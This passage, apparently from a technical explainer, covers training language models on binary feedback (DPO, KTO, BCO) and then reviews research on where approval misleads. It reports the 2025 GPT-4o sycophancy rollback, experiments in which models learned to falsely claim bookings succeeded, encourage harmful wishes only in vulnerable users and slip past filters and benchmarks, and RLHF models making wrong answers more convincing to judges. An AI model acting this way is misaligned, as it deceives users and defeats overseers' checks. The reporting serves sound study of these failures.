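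The number of yes-or-no answers a learner needs depends on the *alignment dimension*. For a list of three pairs of responses, there are 2³ = 8 ways to choose a winner in each pair. The set of reward functions *shatters* a list if, for every choice of winners, some function in the set accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest list that the set shatters. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when this number is finite. If the set shatters arbitrarily long lists, a person's marks on some pairs may reveal nothing about the others, and there will always be more pairs she hasn't marked.

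When the dimension is finite, the learner can train a program to tell a good response from a bad one, then use it to run a tournament among several responses. If each response has a 20% chance of being good, 19 responses include at least one good one 98.6% of the time. Suppose 4 of the 19 are good and the program gets every comparison between a good and a bad response right. Each good response then beats all 15 bad ones, while a bad response can beat at most the other 14 bad ones, so the response with the most wins is good.

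The learner may not need to know the reward function. Suppose every prompt has two responses, a plain one that is always acceptable and a joke that is acceptable only for some prompts. No finite number of answers can show which new prompts allow a joke. But the learner can pick the plain response whenever the model has written one, and if the model has written only jokes, it can pick a joke, since at least one of the model's responses is good. A program that first fits a yes-or-no reward function may wrongly accept the joke and then choose it. Hanneke and colleagues show with another example that any such two-stage method can fail even when learning is possible. They don't know whether a reward model with numerical scores would avoid the problem.

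Separating the stages can also harm exploration. Chen and colleagues show that a learner that fits a reward model and then explores with it can get stuck where it never collects the data that would correct the model. Their method estimates the rewards and the value of later situations together. Kong and Yang can keep the stages separate because their robot has explored thoroughly before anyone asks about rewards.

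### How well the assumptions fit people

Kong and Yang's margin has to hold for every step the program might ask about, not just on average. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the same clip twice gave it the same verdict 76% of the time. If they were equally likely to err on every clip, this would mean an error rate of about 14% and a comfortable margin of 0.36. But the 76% could also come from people who are certain about just over half of the clips and guess at random on the rest, which would leave no margin. The program may also pick out the most confusing cases, as with Christiano and colleagues' clips.

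Kong and Yang also analyse a weaker assumption, which allows close calls as long as they are rare. Under this assumption, the number of questions does depend on the accuracy required. Even in the best case, it can grow like 1/*ε*⁴, where *ε* is the permitted error, so halving the error can take 16 times as many questions.

The theorems also assume that all the answers come from one rule. Suppose every rater is perfectly consistent, but 60% want a tight fold and 40% want a loose one. A randomly chosen rater approves the tight fold 60% of the time. The learner therefore treats the minority's taste as noise, with a margin of 0.1, and learns to fold tightly. A single rater's rule can also change, as Yu and colleagues found with repeated clips.

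Finally, the bounds assume that the person judges the same behaviour in the same way however skilled the robot is. The people in MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment didn't do this. Kong and Yang's method is less vulnerable to this problem because the person answers the whole batch of questions before the robot has learned any behaviour she could get used to. In the other settings, she watches the robot improve.

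Her changing standards could even help the learner. If she judges a beginner against a standard of −9 instead of 0, getting one of the ten steps right raises its chance of a "yes" from 27% to 73%, as if she had judged that step alone. This practice, called shaping, keeps her answers on the steep part of the curve. But a learner that assumes a fixed standard will be misled when she later says "no" to the same fold, and the proofs no longer apply.

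### Large neural networks

Kong and Yang's bound covers linear rules, some simple extensions of them, and polynomials of limited degree. They leave tests with deep neural networks to future work. For a linear rule with a billion separate weights, dim² would be around 10¹⁸, which makes the bound useless. People have trained networks with far fewer answers. Kong and Yang cite experiments in which programs learned complex tasks from hundreds or thousands of answers over about a million steps, and they describe their work as a theoretical validation of such successes. That description overstates the result, because the theorem shows that a few answers can be enough when the hidden rule is simple, but doesn't show that a neural network will find that rule.

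Hanneke and colleagues' theorem applies to neural networks in principle but offers little practical help. A reward model with a billion weights of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16 billion) different reward functions. Shattering *d* pairs takes at least 2^*d* functions, so the alignment dimension is at most 16 billion. Because this bound is finite, learning is possible if one of those functions is the true reward, but the guarantee could require many billions of marked examples. The proof also uses a special learning procedure instead of gradient descent.

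Pretraining could explain much of the gap between these bounds and practice. If a network already has features that make the hidden rule simple, the relevant dimension may be closer to the number of those features than to the number of weights. Kong and Yang's linear examples and Chatterji and colleagues' method both take the features as given, so these theorems don't explain how a network would acquire them.

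## Language models trained on thumbs up and thumbs down

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. A user who presses one judges a single reply, whereas most chatbot training uses comparisons of two replies to the same prompt. Two users rarely type exactly the same prompt, so their ratings seldom form the pairs that the Bradley–Terry loss from the backflip experiments requires.

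A developer could train a reward model to predict thumbs up or thumbs down, then use a policy gradient to train the language model against it. Methods available since 2024 skip both steps and train the language model directly on the labelled replies. They build on a 2023 result about comparisons.

### The reward implied by a change in probability

Before this kind of training starts, the developer makes a frozen copy of the model, called the *reference model*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the usual goal of RLHF, a high reward minus the KL penalty, and write the penalty's strength as *β*. The policy that does best at this gives a reply *y* the probability

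*π*(*y*) = *π*_ref(*y*) × *e*^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*.

Here *π*_ref(*y*) is the reference model's probability, *r*(*y*) is the reward, and *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities for this prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*r*(*y*) = *β* ln(*π*(*y*) / *π*_ref(*y*)) + *β* ln *Z*.

The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*. It depends only on how much more likely the reply has become, so anyone with both models can calculate it.

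Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, which the reference model writes equally often. Their rewards are 1 and 0, and *β* is 0.5. The best policy writes the first reply 88% of the time and the second 12%. The implicit rewards are then 0.5 × ln(0.88/0.5) = 0.28 and 0.5 × ln(0.12/0.5) = −0.72. Both are lower than the true rewards by *β* ln *Z* = 0.72, so the gap between them is still 1.

A comparison depends only on the gap, so the unknown constant cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore puts the implicit rewards straight into the Bradley–Terry formula:

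loss = −ln *σ*(implicit reward of the better reply − implicit reward of the worse reply),

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)). The developer needs no separate reward model, and the language model writes no new text during training.

A loss that uses only the gap between two replies' implicit rewards can improve even when both replies become less likely. This happens, for example, if the better reply's implicit reward falls by 1 and the worse one's falls by 5. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that driving the worse reply's probability towards zero can minimize the loss by itself. It proposes mixing some of the reference model's probability into the term for the worse reply, so that pushing that reply down further eventually stops lowering the loss.

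When a person gives a thumbs up or thumbs down to a single reply, the constant doesn't cancel. An implicit reward of 0.28 could be high for one prompt and low for another, so the training program needs a reference point to compare it with.

### KTO, term by term

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes its answer from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and notice each further gain or loss less. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, turn this into a loss for a single labelled reply:

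- good reply: *λ*_D × [1 − *σ*(*β* × (log-ratio − *z*₀))]
- bad reply: *λ*_U × [1 − *σ*(*β* × (*z*₀ − log-ratio))]

The *log-ratio* is ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*_ref(*y*)), the implicit reward before multiplying by *β*. The weights *λ*_D and *λ*_U, for desirable and undesirable replies, are both 1 by default.

The reference point *z*₀ represents how far the model has moved overall from the reference model. In theory it is the KL divergence between the two. In practice, the program pairs each prompt in a small batch with the reply to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and uses 0 if the average is negative. If the model learns to make any reply beginning with "Certainly" more likely, whatever the prompt, mismatched replies that begin that way also become more likely, so *z*₀ rises and the loss barely improves. To lower the loss, the model has to make good replies more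 likely for the prompts they belong to.

This resembles the baseline in the four-action example, but *z*₀ never decides the direction of the change. A thumbs up always pushes the reply's probability up and a thumbs down always pushes it down. The size of the push is

*λ* × *β* × *s* × (1 − *s*), where *s* = *σ*(*β* × (log-ratio − *z*₀)).

With *β* = 0.1, *z*₀ = 0.5 and *λ* = 1, a reply marked good gets these pushes:

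| Log-ratio | *β* × (log-ratio − *z*₀) | *s* | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.537 | 0.463 | 0.0249 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.0109 |
| −60 | −6.05 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.0002 |

At a log-ratio of 20, the push is 44% as strong as at 2. A log-ratio of 20 means the reply has become about 485 million times as likely, but in a reply of 200 tokens this takes only an 11% rise in the probability of each token. The push is weaker because the model has mostly learned this reply.

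### Wrong labels and hard examples

The last row of the table is odder because the push has nearly vanished, even though the model has moved far from a reply that somebody marked good and the loss is almost at its maximum.

A developer would want this if the user pressed the wrong button. Other examples have taught the model that replies of this kind are bad, and one mistaken thumbs up doesn't undo that. But the label may be right, and the reply an exception that is hard to learn, such as a blunt refusal that was correct in this one case. The formula treats both cases the same way. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may neglect difficult examples that matter, and suggest a lower *β* and more passes through the data. With *β* = 0.01, the reply in the last row would get 91% of the strongest push possible at that setting.

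At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so every log-ratio is 0 and every reply gets a full-strength update. An example is ignored only if training on the others first moves its log-ratio far enough in the wrong direction.

Unlike KTO, DPO makes larger updates the more wrongly the model ranks a pair, so a mislabelled pair keeps influencing training. Ethayarajh and colleagues also consider what happens when people disagree. If 60% prefer reply A and 40% prefer B, and *β* is 0.1, the best policy under DPO still produces B more often than A whenever the reference model favoured B by more than about 58 to 1 (1.5¹⁰). A KTO update in the same situation always makes A more likely relative to B. The comparison is slightly unfair because it compares DPO's final result with the direction of a single KTO step, and DPO also moves towards A from where it started. But it does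 show that KTO favours the majority's preference, which is a drawback for the 40% who prefer B.

### Binary classifier optimisation

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the problem as ordinary classification. Their method, BCO, uses the implicit reward to predict which thumb a reply received:

- good reply: −ln *σ*(implicit reward − *δ*)
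- bad reply: −ln *σ*(*δ* − implicit reward)

They prove that the sum of these two losses is always greater than the DPO loss for the same two replies. Write *a* for the good reply's implicit reward and *b* for the bad one's, and set *δ* to 0. The DPO loss is the logarithm of 1 + *e*^(*b*−*a*), and the classifier's loss is the logarithm of

(1 + *e*^(−*a*)) × (1 + *e*^*b*) = 1 + *e*^(*b*−*a*) + *e*^(−*a*) + *e*^*b*.

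The two extra terms are positive, so lowering the classifier's loss also forces the DPO loss down, even though training never uses pairs.

The bound can be loose. If the good reply has a reward of 1 and the bad reply has a reward of −1, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the classifier's loss is 0.63. With rewards of 4 and 2, the gap is the same, so the DPO loss is still 0.13, but the classifier's loss rises to 2.15 because it classifies any reply with a reward above zero as good. Setting *δ* to 3, halfway between the rewards, lowers the classifier's loss to 0.63 again. BCO therefore sets *δ* halfway between the average implicit reward of the good replies and that of the bad ones.

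The proof also assumes that good and bad replies answer the same prompts. Suppose a chatbot writes good essays but bad code. Most of its thumbs up will come on essay prompts and most of its thumbs down on coding prompts, so the model may learn to avoid all code, not just bad code. BCO trains a small classifier to estimate the chance of a thumbs up from the prompt alone, then weights the loss on each bad reply by the ratio of that chance to the chance of a thumbs down. A bad reply to a coding prompt with a 20% chance of approval gets a weight of 0.25, and a bad reply to an essay prompt with an 80% chance gets a weight of 4.

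In one test that converted AI-generated scores into thumbs up or thumbs down, the plain classifier's replies beat those of GPT-3.5 Turbo 12.2% of the time. Adding the shift *δ* alone raised this to 13.8%, adding the weights alone raised it to 14.8%, and adding both raised it to 16.2%.

BCO still learns from examples that the model gets badly wrong. For the good reply with a log-ratio of −60, it would push about 400 times as hard as KTO. The evidence on which behaviour is better is mixed. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the flattened curve in their KTO loss with the logarithmic one, the model's score on school mathematics fell by 11 points. But on a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, Jung and colleagues found that KTO gained only about half as much as DPO, while BCO, their shifted classifier, gained roughly as much as DPO.

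### The first comparisons of KTO with DPO

The original KTO experiments, from 2024, used models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, which are now far behind the best. They mattered at the time because most people assumed that comparisons were better data than yes-or-no feedback.

Ethayarajh and colleagues split each existing comparison into a reply labelled good and a reply labelled bad. Models trained on this data with KTO matched or beat those trained with DPO at every model size tested. On one 7-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the school mathematics score from 39 to 40, while KTO raised it to 53.5. For another model, human raters compared its replies to 214 prompts with the dataset's own answers. They preferred the model's reply 73% of the time after KTO and 62% of the time after DPO.

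They then threw away 90% of the good replies, leaving one for every ten bad ones. To make up for the imbalance, they raised *λ*_D to 13.33, which made the good replies count for a third more in total than the bad ones. KTO still beat DPO trained on all the data. In another test, they kept only one reply per prompt, which left no pairs and removed 72% of the data. The KTO model beat the dataset's answers 63% of the time, compared with 65% for KTO on all the data and 60% for DPO.

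These labels were converted from comparisons between replies, not collected as thumbs up or thumbs down. A reply that lost a comparison may still have been good, and Ethayarajh and colleagues call their conversion naive. They expect DPO to do better than KTO when the comparisons contain few errors and contradictions, and think KTO won partly because public datasets contain many of both.

### Old replies and fresh ones

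KTO, BCO and DPO usually work *offline*, on a fixed collection of replies, often written by other models. In *online* training, the current model keeps writing new replies, which are then scored. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) compared the two on instruction-following with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using DPO, KTO and GRPO (a policy-gradient method that compares several replies to one prompt). For each method, the online version beat a leading model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as the offline version did.

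Two changes closed the gap without any new replies. The first replaces the reference model with the policy's previous version every few steps. The second clips each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48. Most of the gain came from the first change, but neither was enough alone. With both changes, offline GRPO matched the online version and trained over six times faster. In mathematics, a small model trained with the modified method reached the same accuracy, 59%, while collecting new attempts 64 times less often.

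Liu and colleagues again use prospect theory to explain this. People overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, and they argue that training works best on data that reflects this distorted view. But they didn't measure anyone's perceptions, and the feedback came from a reward model or from checking the answer. The changes also helped in mathematics, where perception should hardly matter, which suggests a simpler explanation. Updating the reference model along with the policy keeps the log-ratios small, in the range where curves like KTO's are steep.

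The method also needs replies that the starting model was reasonably likely to produce. Training on the least likely quarter of the offline replies gave clearly worse results. Thumbs from a chatbot's own users should be suitable, at least until developers have updated the chatbot a few times, because it wrote the rated replies itself.

### Who presses the button

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, and earlier work suggesting that asking for it too often annoys them.

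Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies please the user and 100 don't. If 1% of pleased users press thumbs up and 5% of displeased users press thumbs down, the developer receives 9 thumbs up and 5 thumbs down. More than a third of the feedback is negative, although only a tenth of the replies displeased the user.

The developer learns almost nothing from a missing thumb. Of the 986 replies without one, 891 pleased the user, so silence raises the chance that a reply was good only from 90% to 90.4%. I-SABL could learn from silence because its reward-focused trainers responded to most correct moves. Chatbot users rate very few replies, so KTO and BCO lose little by leaving out the unrated ones.

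The larger problem is that the feedback leaves out people who never press a button, and they may want something different from those who do. KTO's weights can correct the balance of thumbs up and thumbs down, and BCO's can correct for which prompts receive them, but neither can recover the missing views.

Developers can ask another AI model to rate the replies, but good replies are then hard to tell apart. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score replies one at a time. On a scale of 1 to 5, one of the best models gave the better of two replies a higher score in only 50% of pairs and gave both the same score in another 42%. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would also hide the difference, since both replies would get a "yes". Developers can instead ask the model whether a reply is good and use its probability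 of answering "yes" as the score, which worked at least as well for most models.

### Mouse movements, gaze and writing samples

Chang and colleagues paid online workers to question chatbots about unfamiliar topics while a website recorded their mouse activity and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. In 695 tasks, the worker saw two replies side by side and said which was better, so the researchers could test how well mouse activity and gaze each predicted the stated preference.

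Models that read only the question and the replies predicted people's preferences correctly about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Adding mouse and gaze records raised this to 64%. The mouse records helped more, mainly because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long reply. Gaze records helped with short replies. Training eight language models with DPO on the predictions that used these records improved quality nearly three times as much as training them on the text-based predictions.

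At 64% accuracy, a prediction from a mouse record carries about 0.06 bits, so it takes around 17 of them to equal one reliable stated preference. If 2% of users press a thumb, there are 50 mouse records for every thumb, and the mouse records could provide more information in total. This estimate is optimistic, because the errors may not be independent and ordinary users rarely see two replies at once. The 64% may also be too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all their data, including the cases they later tested on.

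In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to write like a particular person without collecting any reactions. They label that person's past texts "yes" and other people's "no", and use a loss like BCO's. Training on these labels unchanged would also penalize traits the person shares with everyone else. For example, the model might learn to write long headlines because other people's headlines are short, even though the person's are short too.

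They therefore treat the other people's texts as a mixture, in which a share *α* resembles the user's own writing. Suppose *α* is 0.5, the average "no" loss is 0.9 on other people's texts, and it would be 1.2 on the user's own. The loss on the part that really differs is then

(0.9 − 0.5 × 1.2) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6,

and training uses this figure instead of 0.9. Over five writing tasks, including reviews and news headlines, Ma and colleagues report consistently better results than earlier methods. They scored the output by how many words it shared with what the person had actually written. This measures imitation, and a person may well want an assistant that writes better than they do.

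### Feedback in what users say next

Users also react in words, by saying "great", repeating the request, or writing "no, the other one". Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) studied such reactions through a game in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*. A person and a model see the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The person describes three to five of them over several messages, and the model has to select exactly those.

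After each round of about 330 games, Chen and colleagues had the original version of the model classify each selection as right or wrong from the person's next words, so nobody had to label the moves. The model could do this despite being bad at the game, because phrases like "not again" mean much the same in any task. The researchers then retrained the playing model on the results. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%.

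They tried six versions for three rounds. Some learned from negative reactions as well, through KTO or a policy gradient, but the best version copied the approved moves and discarded the rest.

The players in this game knew which shapes they wanted and were trying to win. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, a study from November 2026, tested what happens with politer and less informed users. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters did 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that some judge had accepted, and each morning it took a test on other tasks. Before any training it scored about 13 out of 100. After 14 days the averages, mostly over five runs, were:

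| Who decided which attempts to learn from | Test score |
|---|---|
| The shop's own record of the outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

The models trained on their own ratings improved for about a week and then got worse. Five runs that also used user feedback continued for a year. Their scores peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to near their starting level by day 14, and ended at 5.

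Kongsilp then gave the judging to a separate, fixed model that read only the request and the user's reaction. The simulated users now behaved more like people, and some gave up politely. After the model failed to buy one user's shoes, the user said "thank you so much for trying" and left, and the judge gave this full marks. Three of five runs trained on such thanks on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 the next day, and never recovered.

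An improved judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. It mistook 1% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 16%, but it also missed more real approval. After two weeks, four of five runs scored 53 to 60, close to the 63 reached by training on true outcomes. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of the attempts they learned from were real successes. They learned from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp hasn't established whether that caused the decline.

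Even a judge that interprets users' reactions perfectly can't learn from them what the users don't know. In a customer-service test, the customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed the right booking in the database. Many sincerely thanked the agent when it had failed, and 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. Training on the judge's verdicts lowered the share of test tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, perhaps because most of the successes the model learned from were airline tasks.

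These results are a warning about unattended training more than a forecast for large chatbots. All the users were simulated, and the shopping skill was very simple. The model learned little more than to finish the purchase instead of browsing until time ran out, and a collapsed model had stopped buying. A few bad examples can undo a habit like that more easily than they can undo a broad skill. Still, of the 20 runs with a separate judge in the shop, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below.

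### Does "no" carry more information than "yes"?

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that disapproval is a better training signal than approval. What makes a reply better depends on who is asking and why, so no finite set of approvals can fully define it. Mistakes, on this view, are separate and checkable, such as revealing private data, and each new prohibition narrows the range of acceptable replies. Approval also tends to reward agreeing with the user, a problem that became widely known in 2025 through OpenAI's GPT-4o. Cheng offers no new experiments but cites several methods that work with negative examples alone, including one that matched standard reinforcement learning on mathematics by penalising only wrong answers.

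The rarer answer carries more information, whether it is a "yes" or a "no". With 16 chairs, the first "no" carries 0.09 bits and a "yes" carries 4. For a chatbot that pleases its users 90% of the time, a "no" carries 3.3 bits and a "yes" carries 0.15.

The usefulness of a "no" also depends on what the model can already do. A "no" makes one reply less likely and the alternatives more likely, mostly those that already had a high probability. If the model can already do the task, that is often enough, which would explain the mathematics result. If the other likely replies are just as bad, training needs a "yes" to identify the right one. Negative examples are also harder to train on safely, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Chen and colleagues gave each negative move a reward of only −0.1 and reduced its effect further as the move became unlikely.

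KTO weights losses and gains equally by default, although Cheng cites it as support on the grounds that it weights losses more heavily. It can be set to do so, but Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when good replies counted 1 to 1.5 times as much as bad ones. Halving the weight on good replies cut one reasoning score from 52.6 to 30.5, and doubling it cut the score to 45.3. They suggest giving bad replies more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic language. The bad replies did contribute something, since KTO did little better than simple imitation when it was trained on good replies alone with a small *β*.

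Cheng's case for negative feedback is stronger for stated rules than for thumbs down. The rule "never reveal private data" excludes a whole class of replies, while a thumbs down on a 300-word reply excludes only that reply, since the user may have disliked a fact, the tone or the length. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback, and proposes asking people what is wrong with a reply instead of which reply is better. That would probably help, but mainly because people's feedback would no longer be limited to one bit.

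## When approval and the intended goal come apart: GPT-4o and related experiments

A user may press thumbs up because a reply was right, or only because it agreed with her. *Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example through flattery, that doesn't improve the answers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably sycophantic.

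### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

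OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the training, which uses several reward signals to measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs up and thumbs down.

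Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. If a flattering reply scores 1 point less than an honest one on the main reward signal, and each of three changes gives it an advantage of 0.4, the honest reply still scores 0.6 higher with any one change, but the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher with all three.

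OpenAI knows what it changed and how the model behaved afterwards, but it only suspects the cause. It calls its explanation an "early assessment", in which each change "may have played a part". It thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happens generally. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious way to measure how much that signal contributed.

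### Why the tests missed it

The evidence about testing is firmer. Before the release, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The test measured thumbs up and thumbs down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs up will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so this test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. The model also did well on offline tests, which use prepared sets of prompts, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

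Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly raised sycophancy during the hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It didn't promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still considers useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. In its first account, it said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

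### What users reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which appeared in the same month as OpenAI's second account, describes developers deliberately training a public chatbot for approval. They built a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a "love" reaction, then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot. A version that gave these predictions moderate weight received 9.7% more love reactions than the original, and one that gave them a lot of weight received 28% more. The version that gave them a lot of weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond warmly to a friendly goodbye. The developers noticed this by reading the replies, and this version would have looked like the best of the three if they had only counted reactions.

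Long-term satisfaction may have the same weakness. The Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"; Lee, 2026) summarises a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers gave 11 AI models real requests for personal advice. Human respondents told the person asking that they were in the right 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 online forum stories in which most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

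In an experiment with 2,405 people, those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that model more and were keener to use it again. A developer who rewards a model for bringing users back could therefore reward flattery too, though the experiment measured people's intentions after one conversation, not their use over months.

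### Simulated users who approve of harmful replies

A few months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its conversations. After each round, the researchers used KTO, a method that needs only replies marked good or bad, to train the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. They then collected new conversations with the updated model.

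They chose four settings in which they expected approval to go wrong:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking that fails | Hearing that the booking had worked | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky choice | A good experience after the harmful choice | Leave out the drawbacks |
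| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

The model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The same thing happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first tests, a harmful reply could get approval from every simulated user. That is plausible for the booking, because no user could see whether it had gone through. It is much less plausible for the therapy-like conversations, where many people would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-like test but made vulnerable users a minority. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes in that group while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

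Approval feedback can reward a policy for treating even a small minority of users differently. Suppose that, out of 100 users, 98 approve only of honest advice and two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone honest advice earns 98 approvals, and encouraging everyone earns two. A policy that can tell the two groups apart can earn all 100 by giving honest advice to the 98 and encouragement to the other two.

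The model could tell the groups apart because each conversation came with a description of the user. The descriptions made vulnerable users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others seem independent. The effect remained when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. Real chatbots may get similar clues from a user's earlier messages or stored memories.

Behaviour like this is hard to find by sampling conversations. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who reads conversations with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing no vulnerable users. Standard public tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed it. When Williams and colleagues ran these tests, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original model.

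### Remedies that fell short

Williams and colleagues then tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like setting. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safety training had worked.

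Another remedy was to have a separate AI model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a detailed list of principles and one that graded harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. Filtering stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking at all. The filter had trouble recognising this subtler behaviour, and users would also be less likely to notice it.

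Filtering can fail even when it removes every conversation it flags as harmful. In the therapy-like and political settings, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified harmful replies as good for the user. The training had used only the replies, so nobody had taught the model to reason this way. Williams and colleagues point out that such reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its answers, so it is uncertain evidence of any intention to manipulate.

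These experiments can't show how often real users would reward harm, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users approve of bad advice. They also admit that the risky-choice setting is unrealistic. The 2% finding is still useful, because it applies even if only a small minority of real users behave as the simulated ones did.

### People judging answers against the clock

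Developers also pay people to judge replies. A model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can't adapt to her, but it can learn what persuades raters in general. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing.

The experiments used two tasks, question answering and programming. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. For this task, one model trained against a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments, and another trained against a general reward model built from comparisons of chatbot replies. For programming, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple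 tests.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. These people judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and they earned more when they were right. The researchers compared their verdicts with the true answers:

| | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
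|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

True correctness hardly changed in any of the three. With the specialised reward model, people ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes in both cases and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they hadn't become careless.

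The trained model's wrong answers had fewer obvious flaws. Its arguments contradicted themselves less, and its invented evidence sounded more relevant. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests people wrote to check them. This goes further than over-optimisation of a reward model, where a person might still reject the result, because here people examined the answers and approved them.

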